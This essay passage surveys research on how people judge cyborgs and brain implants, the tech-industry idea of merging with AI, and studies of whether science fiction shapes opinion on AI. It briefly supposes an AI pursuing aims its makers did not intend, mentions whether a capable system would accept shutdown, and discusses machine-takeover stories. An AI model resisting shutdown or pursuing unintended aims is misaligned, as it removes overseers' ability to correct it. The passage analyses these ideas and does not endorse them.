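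The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a thing can be closely connected to thinking without being part of it. Even readers who side with Clark may doubt that his examples apply to implants. Nobody else can alter Otto's notebook overnight, charge him a monthly fee for it or read it from another city. If Clark is right that a device can be part of someone's mind, then a company that controls the device controls part of the mind, which makes Murphy's situation worse. Clark anticipated some of this in a chapter called "Bad Borgs?", which covers intrusion, loss of control and other dangers.

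### How people judge bionic limbs and sharper minds

In *Disabled or Cyborg?*, Meyer and Asbrock (2018) studied whether people with machine parts seem cold to others. They recruited 314 adults in Europe and the United States through an online panel and asked about ten groups, including people with physical disabilities, people with bionic prostheses, cyborgs and able-bodied people. Participants scored each group from 1 to 5 on warmth (likable, warm, good-natured) and competence (competent, competitive, independent).

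People with bionic prostheses were rated 0.98 points higher on competence than people with physical disabilities in general and 0.31 points lower than able-bodied people. They were rated about as warm as able-bodied people. Cyborgs were rated 1.33 points lower on warmth than able-bodied people, level with homeless people, even though the questionnaire's definition of a cyborg, a human being with "both organic and biomechatronic body parts", includes anyone with a bionic hand.

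The word "cyborg" itself seems to explain much of the negative view. Meyer and Asbrock mention the ugly, frightening cyborgs of *Star Trek* as a possible reason, although they did not ask participants what they had watched. The definition also mentioned enhanced abilities, so some participants may have been reacting to enhancement. Participants were asked what people in their country think, which makes it easier to be frank but measures the reputation of cyborgs rather than participants' own feelings.

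In a second experiment, 87 people saw photographs of men with disabilities who had simple, more advanced or very advanced devices. Text beside the most advanced devices said they gave the wearer more than ordinary abilities. Average warmth was 3.90 for the simple devices, 4.28 for the middle group and 3.98 for the most advanced, with no statistically significant differences. The experiment was small, but it gives no sign that machinery makes an individual man look cold, even when it makes him stronger than other people. Pity may be a more common problem at work. *Embodied Digital Technologies*, a review of research on robots and prostheses, notes that colleagues may look down on someone in an exoskeleton (a powered or mechanical frame worn on the body) because the wearer appears to depend on it.

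People are more suspicious of changes to the mind. Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019), in *Human or Robot?*, studied products that improve mental abilities. People saw users as robotic and lacking in emotion if the product took them beyond the normal level, but not if the same product restored a lost ability. People who saw users this way were also less interested in trying the product.

This looks like fear of the Cybermen on a small scale, but the machinery cannot be the cause, because the product was the same in both cases. In the second study, the reaction disappeared when the user wanted the enhancement to help other people, and an online advertising campaign gave some support to presenting enhancement this way. People apparently judge the user's motive and take ambition as a sign of coldness.

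The German study *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 1,142 people one of twelve descriptions of a futuristic brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer. The devices were worn, not implanted, and helped with sight, attention or control of the hands. They were meant to restore an ability, maintain it, improve it or extend it beyond the usual human range. People were more willing to use devices that restored an ability and less willing to use those that worked on attention. Differences in how fair and morally right they found the device statistically accounted for both patterns.

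Wehrle and colleagues measured moral judgements and willingness to use such devices in the same questionnaire, so someone who simply disliked the idea could have called it unfair afterwards. Some of the researchers work for Volkswagen. In their second experiment, 1,201 people watched videos of either disabled or able-bodied drivers whose devices responded to their mental workload. Moral judgement again helped to explain why this difference affected people's willingness to use the device.

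### Surveys about brain implants

Elon Musk announced in January 2024 that his company Neuralink had put its first chip into a person's brain, to let people operate a phone or computer by thinking. After the announcement, Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* revisited a November 2021 survey of 10,260 American adults. Seventy-eight per cent did not want a chip that would help them process information faster and more accurately, and 20 per cent did. In a 2016 Pew survey, 66 per cent did not want a chip for better concentration and thinking. The wording changed between the surveys, which may explain part of the rise.

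In 2021, 63 per cent agreed that widespread use of such chips would be meddling with nature, including 81 per cent of highly religious people and about half of the least religious. However, 77 per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move. The chips were also more acceptable to 59 per cent if people could turn the effects on and off, which Murphy and Picard could not do. Fortune (2022) reported this figure with a Pew researcher's comment that the answer "speaks to control".

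British opinion of brain-computer interfaces depended heavily on their purpose. Between December 2023 and March 2024, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues asked 806 adults which kinds of device they would consider for themselves (*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, 2025). Respondents could choose both kinds, so the rows in the table add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Purpose | Would consider an implant | Would consider a device outside the body | Would consider neither |
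|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paralysis | 78% | 51% | 8% |
| Parkinson's disease | 65% | 59% | 7% |
| Dementia | 52% | 64% | 10% |
| Depression | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| Better memory or attention | 13% | 48% | 45% |
| More strength or speed | 11% | 38% | 57% |

People seem to accept brain surgery when the condition is severe and they know of no gentler treatment that works. Half of the respondents would consider an implant for dementia, but an implant for depression was as unpopular as one for running faster. Because depression is an illness, the usual distinction between treatment and enhancement does not quite fit these answers. An objection to machines in the mind does not explain them either, given the openness to a dementia implant.

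Their reasons for refusing an implant were mostly practical. About 74 per cent cited the risk of the operation, 67 per cent the cost and 62 per cent the possibility of a malfunction. Some 36 per cent were worried about hacking, 31 per cent that the device might alter their personality and 25 per cent that it might alter their mood. So some respondents shared the fears found in cyborg stories, but far more were put off by the surgery. Most of the respondents came from an online research panel. Two-thirds had degrees and two-thirds were atheists, so religious objections were probably less common than they would be in the country as a whole.

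People with a disability that an implant might relieve are more willing to have one. *Perception of Brain-Computer Interface Implantation Surgery for Motor, Sensory, and Autonomic Restoration* (Matias, Pixley and Nenadic, 2025) surveyed 71 people who had had a stroke, a spinal cord injury or both. They were very willing to have brain implant surgery, regardless of how much recovery they could expect or how disabled they were.

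In early 2024, YouGov found that one person in five across 17 countries and territories would consider a brain chip, with men more open to it (25 per cent) than women (15 per cent). Interest is higher in devices that don't require surgery. *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported on a poll of 500 American consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which 39 per cent were interested in wearable brain sensors for sleep, focus or mood, and 29 per cent would use a device controlled by thought. The firm invests in technology companies, so it has a reason to look for demand for such devices.

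### Merging with AI to keep up

Some people in the technology industry see merging with machines as a way to survive them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, set out the idea in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". He expected AI to surpass humans and thought that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Merging would avoid this by making people and AI one. According to Inc. Russia, Altman put the merge somewhere between 2025 and 2075 and thought it was the best hope for human survival.

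The idea of merging humans with machines has attracted investment. Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, also believes that humans and machines will become one, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the company's first patient. In January 2026 Altman and others launched Merge Labs with 252 million dollars. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) explains that Merge Labs hopes to use molecules and ultrasound to reach neurons without implants in brain tissue. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which wants to avoid surgery by having people inhale nanoparticles, according to Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

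People use the word "merge" to mean very different things. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge "has already started", citing the place of phones, social media and search engines in everyday life. This is Clark's point about tools, and it is hard to deny, but it isn't evidence that anyone needs a direct link to the brain. If using a phone counts as merging, then merging has not stopped people from worrying about keeping up.

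A direct link between brain and computer would help only if the connection is what holds people back. That is plainly true for a paralysed person, but someone with working hands and eyes reads a difficult report slowly because understanding it takes time, which a faster connection would not shorten. If the AI does the understanding, the pair may perform well, but the person contributes less as the AI improves and keeps up only by depending on it.

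The best reply is that a closer link could keep the person in charge. Bashkansky (2026) makes this case in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, after moving to Conduit, a start-up trying to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Bashkansky argues that AI should be a joyful extension of the user, not a coworker whom one struggles to keep up with. In an imagined morning in 2027, the writer puts on a headband, looks over charts an AI agent has made, and finds the labels confusing and the first paragraph annoying. Conduit's model turns these vague reactions into written instructions and automatically sends them to other agents, which start work. While the writer makes coffee, a passing thought about the next day's lunch leads an agent to update another chart.

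This is a pleasant scene, but it is not obvious who is in charge. The model guesses what the person meant from what people tend to say, and nobody checks the instruction before it goes out. A wrong guess could look just like what the person intended. Clynes and Kline wanted to automate the heartbeat to leave thought free, but here the automated system takes in the thoughts themselves. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) lists privacy and autonomy among the problems that implants would raise, and a headband that sends off unspoken thoughts raises both.

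A merge would also not remove the conflict that Altman feared. If an AI system pursued aims that its makers did not intend, connecting it to people's brains would give it more direct influence over them. If it did exactly what its makers intended, the connected person would depend on the makers, as Murphy does. Joining humans and AI in one team is safer than having two only if the members have some say in what the team does, which the Borg's members do not.

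Timing is another difficulty. A merge could protect people from superhuman AI only if the merge came before such AI or at about the same time. Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", and the companies building AI, including Altman's own, are not waiting for a merge.

The claim that people must merge could still come true through competition. If employers began to prefer workers with enhanced concentration, everyone else would have a reason to get a brain chip even if they didn't want it, just as the machines in *Erewhon* spread because anyone who refused them fell behind. Pew Research Center found in 2021 that most Americans expected people to feel pressure to have a brain chip if the chips became common. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) argues that many people are already getting used to the push to digitise everything, including people.

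## Does watching science fiction change opinions about AI?

Many people suspect that films like *The Terminator* make the public fear AI, just as Meyer and Asbrock suspected *Star Trek* of giving cyborgs a bad name. Researchers have tested this idea in several ways. The effects they found were mostly small, and some went in the opposite direction.

### Three theories of how stories persuade

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre gradually shapes beliefs about the real world. The American communication researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s to explain how television affected heavy viewers. Someone who sees murders on screen every evening may come to think that real streets are more dangerous than they are, even if no single programme persuaded them. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. For AI, it predicts that opinions depend on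 how much science fiction a person has watched over the years and that one film hardly matters. Whether science fiction makes opinions more positive or more negative is harder to predict, because the genre includes both Skynet and Data, the likeable android in *Star Trek*.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig introduced the term, and *Empowering Stories* explains how Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed it into a model of persuasion. Absorbed readers picture the events, feel strongly about them and give them their full attention, so they are less likely to think of objections. This theory predicts that a single film can shift a viewer's opinion toward the story's lesson, especially if the film absorbs them.

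A frame is the storyline that defines an issue for an audience. News about AI often uses a social progress frame, in which technology solves problems and improves lives. Another common frame is Pandora's box, also called Frankenstein's monster, in which technology is out of control and heading for disaster. Frames make some considerations easier to remember than others, so even a one-sentence frame might change an opinion, at least for a while. Many researchers expect opposing frames to cancel each other out when people encounter both.

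A film could therefore influence opinion on the evening people see it, later when something reminds them of it, or as part of a years-long viewing habit. Each possibility needs a different test.

### Reminding people of hostile machines

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested how reminding people of film villains affects their support for AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). All 1,936 participants, a representative sample of American adults, read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements, and the rest read neither.

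The researchers also varied the pictures participants saw. Some saw an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, some saw two real household robots, and some saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. Others saw no pictures. Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, spending public money on it and banning it. The researchers averaged their answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

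The pictures of Skynet and Ultron had no detectable effect by themselves. The statements had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful statement, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the frightening one. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening statements was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues put it at 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had read the hopeful statement would be more supportive about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the statements made no difference.

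Pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful statement beside pictures of the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening one beside Skynet and Ultron. A gap of 0.48 would result if about half the people in one group moved one step on every question, for example from "neither support nor oppose" to "somewhat support". The neutral score was 2, so even people who read that AI might end humanity, with a Terminator next to the text, leaned slightly towards supporting it on average.

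This gap also exaggerates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. Each group had about 120 people, so even if the texts and pictures had no effect, the highest and lowest averages would typically be about 0.3 points apart by chance. Chance probably does not explain the whole pattern, because the extreme groups were the ones whose text and pictures matched, as framing theory predicts. But the texts and pictures together accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in support.

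Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with AI needed a statement to know what to conclude from the pictures. They also point out that participants saw each message once and answered immediately, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts or whether repetition strengthens it. The experiment also did not test how watching the films affects people. A Skynet logo can only remind people of a film they already know.

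The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had earlier tested whether a reminder of science fiction affects views on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They described the experiment, published in 2018, in the political research publication Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do.

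Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier test, and argued that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening. The reason given for having the weapons seems to affect opinions more than a frightening label does. Michael Horowitz, replying to Carpenter on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016), reported that support for autonomous weapons rises when a question presents them as more necessary.

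Young and Carpenter did find an effect among people who had seen a lot of science fiction. These people were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first. The order of the questions did not depend on how much anyone had watched, so the difference it made is reasonable evidence that thinking about the films increased opposition among people who knew many of them. Their greater opposition in general is weaker evidence that the films had an effect, since they had chosen to watch them. Pintér's Hungarian review of the research, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), dates the survey to 2013 and adds that people who had seen frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had seen hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

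### Watching one film or reading one story

Reminders cannot test narrative transportation, because people need a story and time to become absorbed in it. Mara and Appel's experiment, in which a story made an android seem less eerie, is closer to a proper test. *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015) reports that 75 people met Telenoid, a small humanlike robot for talking to someone far away. Some first read a short story about it, some a factual leaflet and some nothing. According to EEJournal's *Giving a robot an origin story*, the experiment took place at the Ars Electronica museum in Austria, and the story presented Telenoid as a "communication robot of the new interstellar time" that helps people on Earth keep up their relationships.

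According to a summary by the blog OnFiction (2015), people who read the story also found the robot more appealing than the others did. The leaflet had neither effect, so the benefit came from more than knowing what the robot was for. Mara and Appel thought a story gives meaning to an object that people otherwise cannot place, which recalls Jentsch's account of the uncanny. The robot in the story was helpful, so the experiment does not show that a story about a murderous Telenoid would have had the same effect.

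In *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), journalists interview a man building a time machine. Those who watched *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what care robots might do, by about one point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later.

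However, they were not detectably more willing to use such a robot. The average difference was 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 points after two weeks. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues emphasise a more encouraging set of results. Watching the film gave people a clearer idea of robots, people with a clearer idea found it easier to see robots fitting into their lives, and people who found this easier were more willing to use one. Only the first link comes from random assignment. The others are correlations, which could arise if people who already liked robots answered all the questions favourably. They also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off, which would explain why the film did not change willingness overall.

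The experiment gives little support to the idea that being absorbed in a film makes viewers easier to persuade. Viewers of the two films were equally absorbed, and the results for the more absorbed viewers did not differ detectably from those for the others. But most of the students were about 21 and the questions were about care in old age, so the students may have had little reason to change their minds.

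None of this evidence tests whether a frightening film changes opinions. Pintér describes a 2024 study in which 128 engineering students answered questions after watching science fiction films and reading an article about people and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But as Pintér points out, the study did not establish what the students had believed beforehand. It also had no comparison group that watched something else, so the films may not have changed the students' opinions.

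Experiments with other dark fiction suggest that viewers do not simply adopt the beliefs in a story. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed 37 people an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government conspiracies, and then asked about their belief in conspiracies. Another 41 answered the questions before watching. The episode did not make its viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies.

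*The X-Files* may be too familiar to persuade anyone, but *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to the usual assumption, the stories did not reduce people's trust in politics. An uprising film might similarly change what people think would be justified if machines revolted, without changing how dangerous they think machines are. The tests of opinion about AI described here mostly asked whether people feared or supported it, so they could have missed such an effect.

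A video can also make robots more welcome by suggesting that they could have more humanlike minds, although such minds make many fictional robots dangerous. For *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), researchers showed people one of two videos, which led them either to believe or to doubt that robots could have conscious minds. Those led to believe it expected to feel more comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots and were more interested in having a robot companion, even though people found the speaker in the other video more convincing.

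Gray and Wegner's readers, by contrast, found a computer that could feel fear and hunger unsettling. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that shop assistants and companions have familiar roles, whereas a supercomputer with emotions has no obvious one. If so, a film's effect may depend more on what its robot uses its mind for than on whether it has one.

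### Years of watching

Showing people a single film is a weak test of cultivation, which is supposed to take years. The simplest test is to ask people how much science fiction they watch and whether they are afraid of robots and AI. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee did this in a representative survey of 1,541 Americans. People who watched more were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, but the correlation was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Viewing accounted for less than half of 1 per cent of the differences in fear between people.

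Summaries can make such a small figure sound more impressive, as when Pintér calls the relationship moderate. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2025) reviews nine works and concludes that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. As the review describes them, none of the nine is an experiment comparing people who watched a hostile machine with people who watched something else. They include Cave and Dihal's catalogue of hopes and fears, a comparison of Chinese and American newspapers, and a study of how to teach ethics with science fiction. The review also seems to count Liang and Lee's survey twice. It credits a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics with the finding that 26 per cent of Americans were markedly afraid, which Pintér attributes to Liang and Lee.

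A better test follows the same people over time. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues interviewed 1,205 participants from the picture experiment again between 21 September and 2 October 2020, about six months after the first interview. In March they had said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues. Brewer and colleagues could therefore compare people who had held the same opinion of AI in March and see whose opinion had changed. If science fiction cultivates fear, frequent viewers should have become less supportive of AI.

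Each step up in science fiction viewing, for instance from a few times a month to a few times a week, went with 0.02 more points of support for AI, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, people who followed technology news nearly every day were about 0.3 points more supportive than those who seldom did. Framing theory would predict this, because news about AI in those months was mostly favourable. Of 114 newspaper and television stories the researchers examined, 55 per cent used the social progress frame and 33 per cent the Pandora's box frame.

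Six months is a short time to look for cultivation. If someone had watched science fiction for twenty years, most of any change in their opinion had probably happened before March, so a method that starts from their March opinion would miss it. But frequent viewers were also no less supportive of AI in March, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education and politics.

The March interviews also included an open question about what first came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Frequent viewers mentioned fiction more often but were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned fiction were no more opposed to AI than those who did not.

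Viewing did predict a change of opinion when combined with news or with conversation, but the two combinations predicted changes in opposite directions. The table shows the average support that Brewer and colleagues' model predicts for the autumn, on the same scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habit | Seldom watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
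| Follows technology news nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the friendly machines of fiction seem more believable and the hostile ones far-fetched. They suggest that conversation might work the other way because frightening machines are better to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not record what anyone watched or discussed. They had predicted the effect of news but left the effect of conversation as an open question, so they explained it only after seeing the result.

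The table also makes the effects look larger than they are for most people, because it compares the extremes of each habit. The average participant watched science fiction only a few times a month. For someone who did all three things nearly every day, the two effects almost cancel. According to the model's published coefficients, this person would be only about 0.1 points more supportive than someone who seldom did any of them. Adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained in autumn opinions from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent.

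### Support for uploading minds

For some technologies, people who watch more science fiction are more enthusiastic. One example is mind uploading, a hypothetical way to copy a person's mind into a computer, which fiction shows as both a blessing and a horror. In "San Junipero", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, two lovers reunite after death in a simulated town, while in another episode a copied mind is electrocuted again and again. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, average support for mind uploading was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly below neutral. Support was about 0.3 points higher for each step up in how often people watched science fiction, so someone who watched it nearly every day would be almost a full point more supportive than someone who seldom did.

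The survey also tested transportation by asking regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. Immersion helped to explain support for terraforming, which means altering another planet so that people can live there, but not support for mind uploading. However, the researchers gave anyone who seldom watched science fiction an immersion score of zero, so their measure cannot cleanly separate immersion from how often people watched.

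Frightening stories might make a technology more attractive by showing vividly what it could do. The horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), for example, helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality. This could explain why viewers who have seen copied minds suffer still support copying minds. A simpler explanation is that people who like the idea of mind uploading also like stories about it. The survey questioned people only once, so its results don't show whether the viewing or the support came first.

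### People choose what they watch

In 2011, the preliminary results of *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* suggested that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. Certain films with sympathetic robots, such as *WALL-E* and *Bicentennial Man*, seemed to contribute. The films may have improved people's attitudes, but people who already like robots are also more likely to watch them. The same problem affects every comparison between fans and everyone else.

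People's choice of what to watch could hide a frightening effect of science fiction or create the appearance of a friendly one. If people who like technology watch more science fiction, and the films make them slightly more anxious, the two influences might cancel and a survey would show no relationship between watching and fear. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for each person's earlier opinion, but they could not remove it, because fans may also respond differently to events over the following six months.

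Age also makes the effect of science fiction hard to isolate. In a 2023 study of Italians that Pintér describes, Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found that people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. They partly attributed this to series such as *Black Mirror* and *Westworld*. This is possible, but young adults also differ from older people in their jobs, their prospects and the technology they use.

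Heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed than others to autonomous weapons, more favourable to mind uploading and about average in their support for AI. If science fiction mainly taught people to fear machines, they should be more negative about all three. The pattern fits better with the idea that fans have stronger opinions about particular technologies, whether they got those opinions from films or already held them.

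A convincing test of cultivation would randomly assign people to watch different series for months and question them before, during and long after. Few people would agree to this, so smaller improvements are more realistic. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment that asks people for their views before and after they read a packet of material like that found online. This design can measure how each person's views change, which Appel and colleagues could not do because they questioned their students only after the film.

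Better questions about viewing would also help, since a question about how often people watch science fiction covers both *WALL-E* and *The Terminator*. The questionnaire in *Attitudes towards AI counseling* asks specifically about media that portray AI as undesirable or a villain, including how often people have encountered them, how unpleasant they found them and how immersed they felt.

### Before and after ChatGPT

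Most of the evidence on opinions about AI and autonomous weapons predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Young and Carpenter's survey dates from 2013, Liang and Lee's from 2015, and Brewer and colleagues' from 2020. Many participants had probably never knowingly talked to an AI system other than a voice assistant, so they had to rely on films, news and guesswork.

Appel and colleagues thought that stories have most influence when people have no working idea of a technology. By this reasoning, films should matter less to people who use chatbots every day. A 2013 study of a city robot, also described by Pintér, offers some support. When participants met the robot, they adjusted their expectations and fears, some formed by science fiction, to what it was really like. Such a meeting might reassure or disappoint people, and either reaction would weaken the influence of films.

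In April 2023, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changed 220 participants' feelings about AI. They ran the experiment then because many people still had little or no experience of chatbots, and researchers already expected that such people would soon be hard to find. If a researcher repeated the 2020 picture experiment now, many participants would compare Skynet with AI programs they had used themselves.

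Newer experiments have also tested separately ideas that films usually present together. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments on an AI called Corion. In one, researchers varied whether a description presented Corion as autonomous. In another, with 276 American adults, they varied whether it presented Corion as sentient. Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day and answered questions about, for example, how harmful it seemed and how cautious people should be with AI. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL is both autonomous and apparently sentient, so audience reactions to the film cannot show which quality alarms people. Written descriptions can separate the two, but they lack the plot, music and two hours of attention that might make a film persuasive.

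Direct experience of AI may weaken the influence of films on some opinions but not others. People who use a chatbot every day can judge whether it gives good advice, but that tells them little about whether a far more capable system would accept being switched off. Nobody has first-hand experience of a machine uprising, so films may continue to influence what people imagine when they are asked about one. Brewer and colleagues asked about developing, funding and banning AI in general, so a viewer happy with Siri but terrified of Skynet could have given the same answers as someone with no strong feelings about either.

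## How film references spread through news and conversation

A survey that asks people how much science fiction they watch counts someone who has never seen *The Terminator* as unaffected by it. That person may still know the plot from headlines, stock pictures and jokes. If so, comparing fans with everyone else would understate the influence of films, because both groups would have absorbed the same images. The tiny correlations between viewing and fear could therefore mean either that films have little effect on fear or that they also affect many people who haven't watched them.

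### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for these second-hand images in long interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. (Pinter is the Pintér who wrote the Hungarian review.) They interviewed 30 students before ChatGPT's release, between October 2021 and April 2022, and 30 after it, between October 2024 and February 2025. They left out students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction.

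The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. Separately, they asked what the student expected to happen. Someone can describe a robot war in detail without believing in it, so the separate questions distinguished what students could imagine from what they believed.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected may still draw on films. That is reasonable, but the seven may be right about themselves, since a person can take an example from *The Matrix* without taking any belief from it.

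In about a third of the interviews, students used well-known films as shorthand. One student, asked about a distant bad future, answered only "Like the Matrix!", evidently assuming that the interviewer would know the rest. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A student who never watched the genre had picked up stories of machine takeovers from other people and internet jokes. One described people fleeing through flames in a war against robots, then added that this probably came from a film whose title he did not know.

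Students gave their bad futures plots but described good ones briefly and vaguely. The bad futures included uprisings, dictatorships run by machines, people with nothing useful left to do and people cut off from one another, which are close to three of the four fears that Cave and Dihal found in fiction. In the good futures, healthcare and education would be better, every country would be safer, and robots would cook and wash the dishes. Ease was by far the most common of Cave and Dihal's four hopes.

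Few students could name a film with a good future, and those who could mentioned *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. None of these is a cheerful story about technology throughout. Some students drew on the pleasant part of a film, before things go wrong.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it mainly to a shortage of stories about good futures. Dystopian films supply turning points and recognisable characters that anyone can reuse, but people describing a good future have to invent nearly everything. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier, but they may have been expressing a wish. One of them said he wanted it to happen.

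The shortage of hopeful stories is a plausible cause, but the interviews are not enough to establish it. People may find trouble easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject. One student similarly said that a future in which everyone is satisfied offers less drama. One check would be to ask the same students to describe good and bad futures for something films have largely ignored, such as farming. If the gap were just as wide there, films about AI could not be the main reason for it.

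Most of the students did not expect the films to come true. They usually thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Students tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, which let them accept the idea without worrying about it now. A few found the films so negative that they became more favourable to AI. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real problem because it sounds like the plot of a film.

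In the second wave, personal experience partly replaced film as a source of ideas about AI. Many students in the first wave had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they did not count as real AI, so science fiction was often their main source. By 2024 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some felt that using these tools had shown them how much films exaggerate. Others found the films a little less far-fetched because a machine could already talk so fluently. Experience also gave students more ideas for good futures, but these were often similar to the present, with better gadgets.

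The sample was small and unusual: the students were young, educated, living in a capital city and studying non-technical subjects, in a country where Hollywood dominates popular culture. Japanese students might have mentioned Doraemon. The two waves also had different participants, so the study can show that the second group talked differently from the first, but not that any individual changed.

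The figure of 50 out of 60 needs careful interpretation, because a question about the worst imaginable future with robots is likely to prompt film references. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for their first thoughts about AI, far fewer mentioned science fiction. The Budapest interviews show how readily people can think of a film when a question calls for one, but they are little evidence of how often people do so otherwise.

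### Frankenstein as shorthand

The idea that fiction works as shorthand predates the current interest in AI. For *Science fiction fears?* (2008), Hughes and Kitzinger held 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, cloning and stem cell research, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Together, participants named more than 40 books and films they thought relevant.

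About half the groups mentioned Frankenstein, but in different ways. One woman used the name to express a real fear of human cloning. Another said the phrase "Franken foods" always made her laugh because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. Counting references alone would not distinguish her amusement from the first woman's fear.

Comparing the three technologies is a better test of whether fiction drives fear. In six months of British press coverage, 9 per cent of articles about GM crops referred to fiction, compared with 13 per cent of those about human genetics and 26 per cent of those about nanotechnology. The focus groups also connected nanotechnology most strongly with fiction, and often knew it only from series such as *Star Trek* and *Red Dwarf*, yet it worried them least. GM crops worried them most, although they could hardly think of any fiction about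 them, with people in three groups suggesting "Jack and the Beanstalk" when pressed.

Three technologies are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in other ways. People eat GM food, whereas few had knowingly encountered nanotechnology. Hughes and Kitzinger attribute the resistance to GM crops to news reports that linked them with powerful companies and a lack of public choice. The only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology was made up of Muslim women, who recalled science fiction devices that identify people on sight. They feared such devices because of the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

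Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and thought that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same moment. One member said that films about cloning would teach people like them until scientists did. Appel and colleagues would expect stories to have the most influence in this situation, which resembles that of the Budapest students who had never used a chatbot.

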